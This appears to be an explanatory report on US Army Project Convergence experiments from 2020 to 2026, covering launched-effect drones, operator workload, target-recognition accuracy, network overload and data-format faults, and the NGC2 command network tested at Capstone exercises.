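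The Army was still studying operator workload two years after EDGE22. One of its analysis centres reviewed earlier research on supervising several uncrewed vehicles and applied it to air-launched effects (Mobility Engineering, *Report on Human Factors Issues Likely to Affect Air-Launched Effects*, 2024). In April 2024, 17 soldiers tried out possible helicopter controls for the drones in a laboratory in Alabama, and engineers changed some of the software on the spot in response. The lead human factors engineer said the data would help the Army set its requirements (Skelley, *Soldiers test launched effects prototypes*, 2024).

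### "By command, not by pilot"

Army leaders described a more ambitious goal at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army in October 2025. Defense One reported in *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’* that Brigadier General Travis McIntosh of the 101st Airborne Division wanted soldiers to fly drones "by command, not by pilot". He said a single drone ambush required four soldiers at the time: one to fly, one to stand guard, one to carry equipment and one to set up antennas.

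Software that flies the drone would replace only the first of those soldiers. The Army would still need lighter equipment and simpler antennas to reduce the rest of the team. The "one operator" at Dugway also relied on other people to prepare and launch the drones.

Major General Clair Gill, the Army's senior aviator, told the same meeting that operators no longer had to keep their hands on the controls all the time. They could program a drone, or even instruct it through a large language model, and its algorithms would carry out the instructions. McIntosh wanted to go further and have drones understand a commander's intent, the purpose behind an order.

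Suppose a commander orders a drone to search a valley for missile launchers because helicopters will land there at dawn. If the landing moves to the next valley, a drone that only follows instructions will keep searching the first, while one that could act on the commander's intent would search the new landing site. This would save the operator a command but give the software more freedom to decide where to look and what matters.

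McIntosh was talking about small, cheap drones that drop grenades, not launched effects. Brigadier General David Phillips, who led the Army's aviation programme office, said at the meeting that the Army had laid the foundation for common control software across its drones. If that works, progress with one kind of drone could carry over to the other.

Later Army accounts of launched effects do not say how many drones one person can direct:

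- Ryan (2025), in *Groundbreaking Launched Effects Demonstration Marks Key Step in U.S. Army Modernization Strategy*, describes the first use of launched effects by operational units, in August 2025.
- Skelley (2026), in *New capability gives Apache ability to control complex unmanned systems*, covers the launch of an ALTIUS-700 from an Apache.
- Marino (2026), in *Launched Effects Program Accelerates Battlefield Reach*, quotes the product manager as saying that drones were changing from "tools" to "teammates", and reports a plan to equip every division by the end of 2026.

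The closest later figure comes from Capstone 6 in July 2026, although it may not involve launched effects. Captain Dominic Sparkling, who commanded a cavalry troop there, told DefenseScoop that swarm software linked three of the troop's 11 drones so that one operator could fly all three (*More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, 2026). This freed other soldiers for different work. The Army had claimed the same number for SCORCH nine years earlier, but this time scouts had the software in a field exercise against an opposing force. Soldiers still identified targets from the video themselves and decided which were worth attacking.

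## What did the 2020 and 2021 experiments reveal about networks and target recognition?

Both experiments showed that the Army could link a sensor to a weapon, but that the link could easily fail. In 2020 a radio connection dropped during an attack. In 2021 routine messages crowded out important ones, and the services interpreted one another's data differently. Target-recognition software worked in the demonstrations, but the officer who directed the 2020 experiment called it "brittle". The Army does not appear to have published the test behind its later figure of 98.8% accuracy.

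### The misses of 23 September 2020

The Army had chosen carefully what to show its leaders and reporters that day. Murray said afterwards that the teams had started six weeks earlier with far more technology and sorted out what was ready. But video showed the target still standing after several of the attacks, according to Government Executive's *Inside the Army’s Fearless, Messy, Networked Warfare Experiment* (2020). Roque reported that as the number of misfires grew, people at the base began to ask whether the network was the single point of failure.

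Published accounts attribute only one miss to the network, the failed attack with a glide munition. One Gray Eagle sent image-based target data to another, without GPS or a laser to mark the spot, and the communications link then dropped briefly. Government Executive could not determine whether the second drone had released its munition. If it had not, it could have tried again once the link returned; otherwise, the munition was used up and might have landed somewhere unintended.

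The cannon shell that landed beside its target probably failed to explode because of a fault in the shell or its fuze, rather than in the network. The gun had received coordinates that were nearly right.

Murray told reporters that missing a couple of targets "really doesn't matter", because the ability to see, decide and act first had worked perfectly. The Army had gone to Yuma to test connections rather than fuzes, so his argument is fair for the shell but weak for the glide munition, whose lost link was one of the connections under test.

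The public knows about these failures partly because the Army let reporters watch. Government Executive noted that the Air Force mostly kept its own networking demonstrations out of sight and told reporters about the successes afterwards.

### "Brittle" software and the 98.8% figure

After the demonstration, Coffman was very pleased with the mapping and with the coordination between aircraft and ground forces, but he called aided target recognition brittle. Brittle software works in familiar conditions and fails after a small change. Coffman told Aviation Week that the recognition software needed more training and had to work on the move over rough terrain, with equipment to steady the sensors. A camera on a bouncing truck takes blurred pictures from constantly changing angles, and software trained on sharp, level pictures may not recognise the same tank.

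Murray sounded much more confident at the law-of-war conference in 2021, where he said algorithms on the Army's experimental platforms could reach about 98.8% accuracy, according to Breaking Defense. By comparison, the Army had considered a Cold War tank gunner ready for battle after he identified 80% of the vehicles on a set of flash cards.

The best clue to the origin of the 98.8% figure is in Osborn's *Future of war will be hyperactive battlefields*. The article quotes Murray as saying that algorithms trained at Project Convergence were "routinely" 98% to 99% correct, and that a gunner's test had about 30 cards. Murray gave the 98.8% figure before the 2021 experiment began, so it probably describes software from the 2020 experiment, which led Coffman to call target recognition brittle.

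Neither account identifies the test pictures, the sensor that took them or the number of vehicle types. It is also unclear whether any vehicles were moving or partly hidden, and whether the Army tested the software on pictures it had not used for training. If the test pictures closely resembled the training pictures, Murray and Coffman could both have been right.

An experimental Air Force target-recognition program performed well under ideal conditions, but its performance fell sharply after a subtle change in those conditions, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Its true success rate was closer to 25%. This was a different program, so the result does not show that the Army's figure was wrong, but it does show why a success rate means little without the test conditions.

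The flash-card comparison is also weak because every card shows a military vehicle, whereas a drone over a valley sees mostly rocks, sheds and farm lorries. Suppose the drone's software examines 10 enemy launchers and 990 harmless objects, and is right 98.8% of the time about both. It will flag about 10 launchers and about 12 harmless objects, so more than half of its alerts will be false.

A gunner who was right 80% of the time would raise 198 false alarms on the same objects, so the software still does better in Murray's comparison. But 98.8% accuracy does not mean that 98.8% of the targets the software reports are real.

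In Osborn (2024), *Warfare commander says AI will dominate future hyperactive battlefield*, Murray, by then retired, repeated that algorithms could reach 99%. But he warned that opponents would try to spoof them and that someone could corrupt their training data. A test on undisguised vehicles would not measure how well target-recognition software copes with either threat.

### A much larger experiment in 2021

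The second experiment brought in the other services and far more equipment. The table is based on accounts in Breaking Defense, Government Executive and the CSIS discussion, and the 2021 attendance comes from Richardson's 2022 article in *Joint Force Quarterly*.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | 34 | About 110 |
| People | About 500 | Nearly 1,500 |
| Scenarios | One, from sensor to weapon | Seven |
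| Links between sensors and weapons | 6 | 27 |
| Coverage of Yuma by low-orbit communications satellites | A few minutes | Nearly continuous |

Richardson's article gives a higher figure of more than 180 technologies, perhaps because it includes supporting systems. The other services supplied 35 of the 110 in the earlier count.

Three of the seven scenarios involved several services: building a shared picture of the battlefield, defending against missiles and aircraft, and attacking targets with one another's weapons. The other four covered reconnaissance by robots, a ground attack aided by artificial intelligence, supply and maintenance, and a helicopter assault by soldiers wearing augmented-reality goggles.

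A board that included 19 three-star officers met monthly to plan the experiment and took about six months to agree on its five questions. Two were about which technologies would help the services fight together and break through enemy defences. A third was about how artificial intelligence, robotics and common data standards would speed up decisions. The last two were about how much network capacity the services needed and how the equipment would perform when an enemy disrupted communications. Lambert's team of more than 300 observers and analysts then turned the questions into things they could measure.

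Each scenario ran for about a week, and on Fridays the teams worked without some of their GPS, satellite or radio links. Richardson joked that on some Mondays they had disrupted the network themselves. They also overloaded it on purpose a couple of times to find its limit.

#### Soldiers launch the drones

Scientists and engineers did much of the work in 2020, but in 2021 soldiers from the 82nd Airborne Division charged, loaded and launched small drones from light trucks. An official photograph in Hunter (2021), *Project Convergence 21*, shows two privates checking one before a launch on 14 October. The accounts describe it only as a small air-launched effect, but it was probably an ALTIUS-600, which a Black Hawk also launched that autumn.

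Launching the drones from a truck is easier than launching them from an aircraft. Jim Thomson of Rugen's aviation team said that fitting them to aircraft had taken a tremendous amount of work (Schauer, 2021, *Yuma Proving Ground supports cutting-edge technology testing during PC 21*). Breaking Defense watched a Black Hawk with DARPA software release a small drone autonomously.

In the helicopter assault, an air-launched drone flew ahead, spotted a threat on the ground and sent back live video. The pilots warned the other crews, and the helicopters switched to another route, so the drone was useful without anyone having to fire a weapon.

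Rugen's team also nearly tripled the reach of its airborne network while using fewer aircraft. The team gave no distance, but three times the 2020 reach of 61.9 kilometres would be about 186 kilometres. Richardson said at CSIS that a mesh network had extended a division commander's reach by more than 150 kilometres, which roughly fits, although he may have meant a different network.

Long-endurance drones did much of this relaying. In C4ISRNET's *Five things the Army learned about its network at Project Convergence 21* (2021), Brigadier General Jeth Rey, who led the Army's network team, said he had not realised how important it was to keep a relay overhead for 20 to 26 hours. At four hours a flight, covering a full day would take at least six ALTIUS-600s in turn, so a launched drone suits a short gap in the network better than a permanent one.

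#### Robots search an area together

The 2021 robots were more autonomous than those of 2020, which had followed waypoints. Soldiers gave four ground robots and several small drones an area to search and the types of target to look for. The machines left the roads, avoided obstacles, and coordinated with each other on how to cover the ground and report what they found. They came much closer to being a swarm than the six ALTIUS drones of the year before. Defense One's *What Worked, What Didn't at Army’s Second Connect-Everything Experiment* (2021) reports two tethered drones, whereas Breaking Defense reports four drones, so the two articles may describe different runs.

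Colonel Andre Abadie, who helped plan the experiment, said one robot could have others check a possible tank from the air or from another angle. If each of two robots mistakes one lorry in 10 for a tank, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one lorry in 100. Robots running the same software, trained on the same pictures, will probably make some of the same mistakes, so a second check would help less than this.

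The robots could not yet have done this in a war, because they relied on GPS and LIDAR. Abadie expected to "die soon" if he used LIDAR in battle, because it measures distance with laser pulses that an enemy can detect.

### How network faults could delay or misdirect a shot

#### Too many position reports

Vehicles and soldiers on the network broadcast their own locations. Magsig said at CSIS that on some days these reports took up 96% of the network's bandwidth because they arrived hundreds of times a second.

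Suppose a link carries one megabit per second and a drone needs to send an eight-megabit picture of a possible launcher. On an empty link, the picture arrives in eight seconds. If position reports fill 96% of the link, it takes 200 seconds, ten times the Army's well-known 20 seconds, and the soldier must either wait or approve the attack without the picture.

Sending position reports a tenth as often would cut the time to about nine seconds, but it would make the map less current. A friendly truck that moves at 10 metres per second and reports every 10 seconds can be 100 metres from its symbol on the map. A gunner who trusts the map could fire too close to the truck.

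Video also wasted capacity. Soldiers in the helicopter assault sent stabilised video to one another's goggles, but one of the organisers told Breaking Defense that a still picture would often have done the same job at a higher resolution. Richardson wanted the drones and vehicles to process more of their data themselves and send back only what others needed.

Protection against jamming can make the shortage worse. Colonel Eric Van Den Bosch of the network team told Defense One that techniques for making a mesh network more resilient could reduce its range or capacity. If such a technique halved the capacity of the link in the example, the position reports alone would no longer fit.

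#### Different formats and missing fields

The two dozen or more message formats caused trouble even before anyone translated them. A Joint Staff team sent to Yuma found that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps filled in the same joint messages differently. According to Abadie, adding three fields would have let them all use the messages the same way.

He did not name the fields, but a missing sighting time, for example, could send a shot astray. Suppose a Navy sensor reports a launcher five minutes before the Army's software receives the message. If the translator drops the time of the sighting and the software treats the report as new, the gun may fire at a spot the launcher has already left. At 10 metres per second, the launcher could be three kilometres away. If the operator notices the gap and telephones the ship, the shot will be late.

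Writing a translator for each pair of formats soon becomes impractical. Connecting 24 formats this way takes 276 translators, whereas a common format needs only 24, one for each existing format. Richardson said the services would have to keep translators for old equipment because replacing it all would cost too much, but he wanted new equipment to share a standard from the start. "We don't want a translator anymore," he said in C4ISRNET's *Project Convergence reinforces the need for shared standards across the services* (2022).

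The Army also tried data fabrics, software that lets separate systems find and exchange one another's data. Rey said the 2021 links from sensor to weapon would have been impossible without one. But according to Richardson's article, none of the five data fabrics that the services tested was mature enough. Both can be true, because engineers can keep an unfinished product running for a few weeks of desert testing.

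Richardson also found that gateways that passed data between the services' networks became single points of failure. If every Navy report reaches an Army battery through one gateway, a fault there can block them all. The Army has kept adding software since, and its new command network had brought together more than 40 applications by July 2026, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

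#### Map symbols that changed meaning

Magsig's team expected the shared battlefield picture to be a warm-up exercise and gave it a week, but it took three. The team wanted the services to exchange map data without the central system they normally relied on, in case an enemy disabled it. Some graphics arrived upside down or reversed, and a green box on the Navy's map appeared as a red box on the Army's. Magsig estimated that the maps were about 95% integrated by the end.

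He did not explain what the boxes stood for. If green marked a neutral ship and red an enemy one, an Army officer could approve an attack on the neutral ship while following every rule. A reversed graphic could do similar harm by putting a boundary on the wrong side of friendly troops. Even a harmless error would slow operators down once they stopped trusting the map and began checking each symbol by radio.

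Murray said a commander who wanted the whole picture would need four screens, one for each service's system. He blamed procedures more than technology, because each service had its own rules about what to display and when.

#### No message for a destroyed target

Without a standard damage report, units could waste weapons even if everything else worked, because FIRESTORM's check for duplicate attacks would not necessarily prevent a second attack on the same target after the first had finished.

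If an Army shell destroys a launcher and an Air Force drone arrives 10 minutes later, the drone's software could recognise the shape of the wreck and report a launcher. Unless a message has marked the target as destroyed, FIRESTORM may recommend another shell, delaying fire on a working launcher nearby and perhaps giving it time to drive away.

The teams' proposed format would help only if the reports were accurate. In 2020, a shell landed in the right place but did not explode. If someone had reported a kill because of where it landed, the software would have removed an intact target from its list.

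### Correcting the algorithms in the field

When the recognition software misclassified a target in 2021, Lambert said at CSIS, soldiers looked for the reason and adjusted the algorithm between runs of the experiment. If the software mistook a fuel lorry in deep shadow for a launcher, for example, they could add correctly labelled pictures of the lorry, retrain the software and test it again.

The Army had seen the need for this a year earlier. Lieutenant General Charles Flynn told Government Executive that units had to call a specialist in a distant city and might ask for a change within 12 hours, by which time the enemy would have changed something too. About 25 people were due to start training as soldier-programmers in January 2021. More than 15,000 soldiers had expressed interest in the programme, and its second course had 30 places.

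Quick corrections are risky because software that soldiers retrain on one lorry in the Yuma desert may learn to recognise only that lorry, and a test on the same lorry would not reveal the problem. A fair test would use vehicles and terrain that were not in its training data. Lambert said each environment affected the algorithms differently, and he wanted a huge library of data so that the algorithms could work anywhere in the world.

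Changing the software between runs also makes the results harder to interpret. If the software fails on Monday and succeeds on Thursday after three changes, averaging the two results doesn't show how well any version the Army could use would perform.

### Spoehr's warning and the Army's reply

Thomas Spoehr, a retired lieutenant general who directed defence research at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, admired the 2020 experiment. He praised the Army for accepting its failures, including the lost link between the two Gray Eagles. But he warned in *Project Convergence: Its Success Could Draw Army Astray* (Spoehr, 2020) that success could ruin the project.

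Spoehr argued that every service and programme would now want a place, and that the extra money and attention would make failure embarrassing. The Army might then turn its experiments into demonstrations with results settled in advance, and use the event to win support for its budget. The size of the event could also make the results hard to interpret. He advised the Army to set its questions early and admit only the participants and systems that would help answer them.

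Magsig said at CSIS that Spoehr had contacted the organisers with this warning. In reply, Magsig and Lambert contrasted the series with the earlier Network Integration Evaluations. Magsig thought those trials had begun well but grown until they were no longer useful. Lambert, who had worked on them, compared them to a "petting zoo", where companies brought equipment for the Army to try with almost no prior laboratory testing.

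After the 2020 experiment, the Army set up a laboratory at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, where engineers could connect equipment and work on faults before hundreds of soldiers gathered in the desert. Its first communications exercise took place in January 2021, according to the U.S. Army's *Lab-based integration efforts advance multi-domain dominance* (2021). At an intelligence conference that October, Army Futures Command's intelligence chief, Ed Mornston, said further exercises had shown that the Army's own weapons had problems exchanging data, Breaking Defense reported. Some of the most important new systems did not work with one another.

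The reply's point about the laboratory is more convincing than its claim to limited aims, even though the laboratory did not prevent the three-week struggle over the shared map. In a single year the Army tripled the number of technologies and went from one scenario to seven, which is the kind of growth Spoehr had warned about. The five questions imposed some order, but almost any new device could help answer a question about which technologies would help the services fight together.

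There is less sign that the Army settled the results in advance. Its officers volunteered that position reports had flooded the network and that the scenario meant as a warm-up had been the hardest. But Breaking Defense reported that the Army held no live demonstrations at its November media day, so reporters could not count the misses as they had in 2020.

Spoehr worried about what the Army would learn, but the other services needed the lessons too. In April 2025 GAO found limited awareness across the Pentagon of the lessons from its data-sharing experiments, and recommended a formal way to share them. Until the Pentagon has one, another service could run its own three-week desert experiment and find a fault the Army had already found.

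## How did the drones fare in larger exercises and against opposing troops?

Launched drones kept finding targets as the exercises grew, but the Army has not published how often they succeeded or how many the opposing troops jammed or shot down. Whole units gradually took over from engineers. At Capstone 6, the units faced a professional opposing force that was free to choose its own moves. Jamming, heat and hills interrupted drone flights there. No public sensor-to-shooter time from any of the events was measured under jamming.

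| Event | What launched drones did | Could the opponent react freely? | What the Army published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 experiment | The main accounts mention none | Not stated | No times or success rates |
| Capstone 4, 2024 | A robot platoon had loitering munitions launched from tubes | Apparently, outside the live-fire event | A hundredfold speed-up "at times", from an unclear baseline |
| Capstone 5, 2025 | Made first contact ahead of an assault | Some troops faced live opponents, but it is unclear whether the drones did | No results for the drones |
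| Lewis-McChord trial, August 2025 | Soldiers tried short-range drones | Apparently not, since the known targets were replicas | No results |
| Capstone 6, 2026 | Searched for targets, reported them and struck | Yes | No times |

### More missiles in 2022 and more robots in 2024

The 2022 experiment was mainly about scale. Defense One's *The Military’s Network Warfare Experiment Scaled Up This Year* describes a maritime scenario that linked Camp Pendleton in California with Hawaii and Australia. The UK government's *UK scientists support British Army in US experiment in California* reports that several thousand American, British and Australian personnel took part. General James McConville, the Army's chief of staff, said the missions now involved "many, many missiles" instead of one missile against one target.

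This test was harder than the single-target test that produced the 20-second figure. The officials did not say how many targets the network handled or how long each took. AI software called Synchronized High Optempo Targeting compared sensor data with the commander's rules on what to attack, then picked the best targets. FIRESTORM does some of the same work. The Army ran a separate large test of launched drones that spring, at EDGE22.

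At Capstone 4, Coffman, by then a lieutenant general, enlarged the simulated threat tenfold, according to Defense Daily's *Officials Detail ‘Monumental’ Data Sharing Between Joint Force, Allies*. Some soldiers also faced live opposing troops from the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, known as Blackhorse, which plays the enemy at Fort Irwin all year and knows the ground well.

*Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes a platoon of 18 infantry soldiers that took drones and ground robots into exercises against Blackhorse. Five of the soldiers ran the air section. A "hunter" team flew a reconnaissance drone, and a "killer" team had tube-launched Switchblade loitering munitions and a drone that dropped small bombs. The Switchblades were the platoon's closest equivalent to a launched effect.

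The article reports "tremendous success", with the air section destroying whole platoons and armoured vehicles before any soldier fired a shot. But it combines results from Fort Irwin with those from earlier exercises and does not give the number of flights or drones lost, so readers cannot tell how well the drones did against Blackhorse in particular.

Young and Winstead are more specific about the problems, all of which could arise without any action by an opponent. Radios, drones and robots could jam one another unless somebody planned their frequencies. The ground robots could not go far from their operators, although a relay drone could extend their range. Riflemen often opened fire too early, before the robots had drawn the enemy's fire.

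### First contact at Capstone 5

In Capstone 5's scenario, an enemy had captured Fort Irwin. Earlier capstones had split the technologies among separate events, but the Army put all its forces into one scenario for this one, according to Defense One's *Army's latest networked-warfare experiment 'took back' Fort Irwin* (2025). Uncrewed boats swarmed enemy ships off San Diego, and aircraft attacked the air defences. Missiles hit the base just before helicopters landed troops and ground vehicles drove in. The attackers then had to defend what they had taken.

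Launched drones went ahead of the main assault force to make first contact with the enemy. Everstine reports in *Debrief* that ground forces at the front launched the first drones and that Apache helicopters and large "mother-carriers" also took part.

The Army launched drones from the ground in at least two ways. One used a launcher called STILETTO. A photograph by Schwab (2025), in *Survivable Tactical Intelligence Launch Effect Target Tracking Observation system (STILETTO)*, shows it preparing to launch an Altius drone. The other was much smaller. A photograph published by Air Force Reserve Command shows a soldier of the 82nd Airborne Division about to launch a short-range drone to scout and find targets. Launching from the ground at the front requires no aircraft near the enemy, but the drone starts lower, so hills are more likely to block its radio.

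Everstine calls the drones swarms and presents the exercise as a sign of growing autonomy. The clearest example of autonomy involved a different drone, RAPTOR. Fire support specialists pointed lasers at possible threats to produce coordinates, and RAPTOR then launched itself, according to Scientific Systems, which makes its software. This is useful, but people still chose where to look, and launching automatically requires much less autonomy than several drones deciding among themselves how to search a valley.

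Forces News' *British soldiers overcome opposing force* reports that British infantry at Capstone 5 fought American soldiers who played the enemy. The launched drones may have had an easier time, because the assault depended on the air defences falling before the helicopters arrived, and the planners may have fixed that outcome in advance. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Army also used the event to test its own electronic warfare equipment, but jamming an enemy does not show that the Army's own drones can survive jamming.

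Liang (2025) reports in *The INSIDER daily digest* that the event drew on about 250 technologies. With so many in one battle, it would be hard to show how much the launched drones contributed to the result.

### Soldiers try the drones at Lewis-McChord

In August 2025 the Army gave short-range launched effects to soldiers of the 7th Infantry Division at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state. Special operations aviators and Special Forces soldiers also took part. In *U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground supports milestone user test of launched effects*, Schauer (2025) calls this the first time an active-duty unit had used the technology.

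The "first" in that claim probably means the first unit to receive equipment from the programme that was preparing to supply every division. Soldiers of the 82nd Airborne had already launched small drones from trucks in 2021, and at least one prepared to launch a drone at Capstone 5. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Gargan, who led the Army's work on launched effects, called the trial the first delivery to a unit in the command that supplies most of the Army's combat forces.

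The soldiers searched for realistic replicas of military vehicles, self-propelled howitzers and anti-aircraft guns. Staff from Yuma placed the replicas at locations the organisers had chosen, and others ran equipment that imitated enemy radar. This is a reasonable way to test whether soldiers can operate a new drone, but the crew of a real howitzer can drive it away when they hear an engine, and a radar crew that fears an attack can switch off its radar.

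Schauer describes launched effects as semi-autonomous "wolfpacks" that can adapt to changing conditions, but gives no example of this from Lewis-McChord. The Army wanted the soldiers' opinions so it could improve the drones and the instructions for using them. It has not published how many targets the drones found.

### How the new network carries a drone's report

By then the Army was also replacing the network that carries such reports with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which has four layers, according to GAO. The transport layer is the radios and satellite links that move data, and the infrastructure layer is the computers and cloud storage. The data layer gives every program a common source of information, and the application layer contains the programs soldiers use.

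The older route from a target report to a howitzer passed through several groups of staff. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) describes it for an army division:

1. A strike cell checked the target, largely by hand.
2. A second cell managed the airspace and chose the kind of weapon.
3. A third group picked the artillery unit in the best position with enough ammunition.
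4. The fire direction cell received the target and passed the mission to the gun.

Each group had its own software, so data could stall between any two of them. NGC2 lets them all work from the same data. People still have to make decisions, such as whether the shell's path is clear of helicopters.

In Anduril's account of a late 2025 exercise, carried by ASDNews as *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025), a Ghost-X drone sent live video over a mesh network. Artificial intelligence models detected T-72 tanks in the video, and a program called Sky Saber marked one as hostile. Soldiers reviewed the information and decided to strike. After the artillery rounds landed, the models compared images from before and after to check for damage.

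The damage check could supply the reports that were missing in 2021. It might also have caught the 2020 shell that failed to explode, because the target would have looked the same in both pictures. The hostile label is more worrying because the software applied it before the soldiers reviewed the target. At EDGE23, a soldier had marked the missile site as hostile.

The 25th Infantry Division used a private 5G network for the final link to the guns, with satellite radio as a backup, according to the U.S. Army's *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders’ readiness across the Pacific*. In the same exercise, the division fed drone video and damage reports into its fire-control systems and fired real rockets and howitzers. Lockheed Martin (2026), which led the team that built the division's version of NGC2, said this cut the time between spotting a target and clearing the airspace,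 but gave no figure.

#### Did it replace the software of 2020?

NGC2 has replaced some of the 2020 software in the units that tested it, but not across the Army. Its Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), the new software in the September 2025 howitzer comparison, is due to replace AFATDS, which entered service in 1995. Breaking Defense reported that soldiers preparing for that comparison spent more than two hours fixing a problem with how AFATDS counts days. The delay is a good argument for newer software, but officials said the exercise was meant to check that the system worked, not to stress it.

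*'It's about lethal formations'* (Heininger, 2025) reports that the division was due to fight Capstone 6 with NGC2 instead of the older systems. FIRESTORM does not appear in the Army's main descriptions of NGC2. Its closest counterpart is a Palantir program called TWB, which managed targets and allocated resources to each in the September exercise, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2*. The Army still wants software that matches targets to weapons, but it seems to have replaced FIRESTORM, the program it used in 2020. It is unclear whether the new program contains any of FIRESTORM's code.

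#### Drones before the network

Most divisions may receive launched drones years before they receive NGC2. The Army planned to give every division launched effects by the end of 2026. It tentatively aims to field the full NGC2 network to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, GAO reported in August 2026. Until then, many units would have to send drone reports through older systems.

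GAO doubted that the Army could judge whether it would meet even the 2032 goal. The Army had no detailed schedule showing which units would receive the network in each year after 2027, and it had not estimated the cost over the network's whole life. The Army had requested about $3.3 billion for fiscal year 2026. Officials put the cost of equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone at more than $1 billion.

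Officials estimated annual costs by assuming the Army would equip two divisions or corps a year. At that pace, it would equip 12 from 2027 to 2032. Including the 4th Infantry Division, the total would be 13, two short of the goal, so the Army would have to equip more than two in some years.

GAO recommended a detailed schedule and a full cost estimate. DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans* reports that the Pentagon accepted both but said the Army had since identified which units would receive the network each year. The cost estimate was still being checked.

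### Capstone 6 and a free opponent

Capstone 6 brought nearly 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand to the desert with more than 90 technologies. A normal exercise at an Army combat training centre involves about 4,000 soldiers, according to Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence to stress-test next-gen comms gear in sweltering Mojave Desert* (2026). The 4th Infantry Division rehearsed in May against one of its own battalions, then fought Blackhorse at Fort Irwin for nine continuous days.

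Brigadier Karen Peek, who commands a British reconnaissance and strike brigade, said a trained opponent free to act made the exercise more demanding than a scripted one, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. Such an opponent can attack from an unexpected direction or hide until a drone has to return.

#### What the launched drones did

The exercise included an ALTIUS-600, the same kind of drone that had flown at Yuma six years earlier. Hürriyet Daily News reports that it searched for possible targets before someone directed it towards one, while an autonomous Canadian Cessna watched from above. It is unclear whether the drone was sent for a closer look or a practice strike, and whether Blackhorse tried to jam it or hide from it.

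Ballew reports that a medium-range launched effect used NGC2 to send a target's coordinates to a corps headquarters, the level above a division. The headquarters could decide what should attack the target. This was closer to the Army's original idea than a drone that reports only to its own operator, because a corps can call on weapons far beyond the reach of frontline troops. Ballew describes the data flow as real-time but does not say how long the decision took.

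The scouts' smaller drones seem to have been less connected. Anduril told DefenseScoop that its Bolt-M, a small armed drone, was linked to NGC2. But none of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said the drones they tested were on the network, and some did not know whether they were. Without that link, an operator who wants artillery fire has to report the target another way, perhaps by radio, as in a traditional call for fire.

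The small drones were still useful. Lieutenant Nicholas LeClair's scout platoon lost two Bradley armoured vehicles on the first day, leaving him with one Bradley and a few soldiers on foot. They set up a drone in a corner of the valley and knocked out passing enemy vehicles without showing themselves. This is one officer's account of one fight, but it is better evidence than a hit on a parked target because the enemy was moving and had just beaten most of the platoon.

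#### Jamming

Soldiers told DefenseScoop that the opposing force's jammers made their video feeds "wonky" until they flew the drones higher, beyond the jammers' reach. Climbing makes sense against a jammer on the ground, but it can make a drone easier for radar and gunners to find. Hürriyet Daily News reported that an uncrewed aircraft called Shadow kept its connection when Blackhorse tried to disrupt its frequencies. The article doesn't give the distance or jamming power, so it is weak evidence of how well an ALTIUS would resist jamming.

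The soldiers also flew the drones much shorter distances than the makers advertise, partly because the whole division shared the airspace and drone teams had limited time to fly. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett had flown the Bolt-M less than half its listed range of more than 12 miles (19 kilometres).

Short flights make jamming easier to resist. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so an operator's signal is four times as strong at six miles as at 12. A jammed drone that still receives its operator's signal at six miles might lose it at 12.

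Hills interrupted the signal too. Scouts placed the Neros Archer drone's antenna away from their observation post so that the enemy would not trace its signal to them. When the drone flew out of the antenna's range, they sometimes had to carry the antenna up a hill to reconnect. Specialist Christopher Frank said this "might not be the smartest thing", since it could expose the team.

#### Heat, batteries and a malfunction

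The temperature reached 50.5°C, and the lithium-ion batteries in the drones and other robots performed poorly. Bennett said the Bolt-M could overheat if it stayed in the air too long, which is a problem because its operator may have to wait for a target to appear. Anduril acknowledged the overheating and said it was working on the drone's cooling, software and operating procedures.

The network's hardware also overheated. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water, Major General Ellis said in DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Troops found the live map of friendly positions useful but reported fairly frequent connection faults and programs that did not show them all the data they needed. Ellis said in Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) that the shared map was what had really worked, because it helped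 the division move and fire faster.

Batteries also limited how long scouts could keep a drone flying. On their first day, one team carried 11 batteries and the Archer's case to an observation post and arrived exhausted. The team then settled on carrying two batteries. A drone launched from a helicopter or truck avoids much of this problem because soldiers do not have to carry it up a hill.

Hürriyet Daily News reported that one drone malfunctioned during an early test, but did not identify the drone or the cause. Causes were hard to establish at Capstone 6, partly because the division kept the manufacturers' staff out of the training area. That made the test more realistic, since company engineers may not be there in a war. But a spokesman for Teledyne, which makes another of the scouts' drones, said operators had received very little training, and the companies could not easily tell operator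 error from a drone fault.

### Did anyone repeat the 20 seconds under jamming?

No public result from these events shows a 20-second sensor-to-shooter time under jamming. The closest figure comes from the September 2025 exercise, where artillery crews with the new software were "digitally ready in under 30 seconds", according to Defence Industry Europe. That time covers only setting up a gun's digital connection, not finding a target, approving the attack or sending the order. The Army planned to add jamming only in later exercises.

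DVIDS reports that the 4th Infantry Division's rehearsal in May 2026 included cyber and electromagnetic attacks based on real threats, but gives no times. After Capstone 6, the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) said NGC2 had shortened the digital part of the kill chain and let soldiers attack more targets in less time. It did not say by how much, or whether anyone had measured these gains while Blackhorse was jamming.

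Borgeson reports that at Capstone 6, simulated units sent extra messages over the network so that NGC2 would carry traffic closer to a large army's, and the simulation team could raise or lower the volume. This was a useful test of the overload that had troubled the network in 2021. Jamming is a different problem because a network with spare capacity can still lose the one link a drone depends on.

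When a link fails, NGC2 can switch to another route. The Army calls this auto-PACE, after the primary, alternate, contingency and emergency routes the network keeps for data. If a drone's report normally reached the gun in 20 seconds, and the network took 15 seconds to detect that the main route was jammed and switch, the report would take 35 seconds, still far less than 20 minutes. But if a jammer blocks the drone's own radio, backup routes further along can't help.

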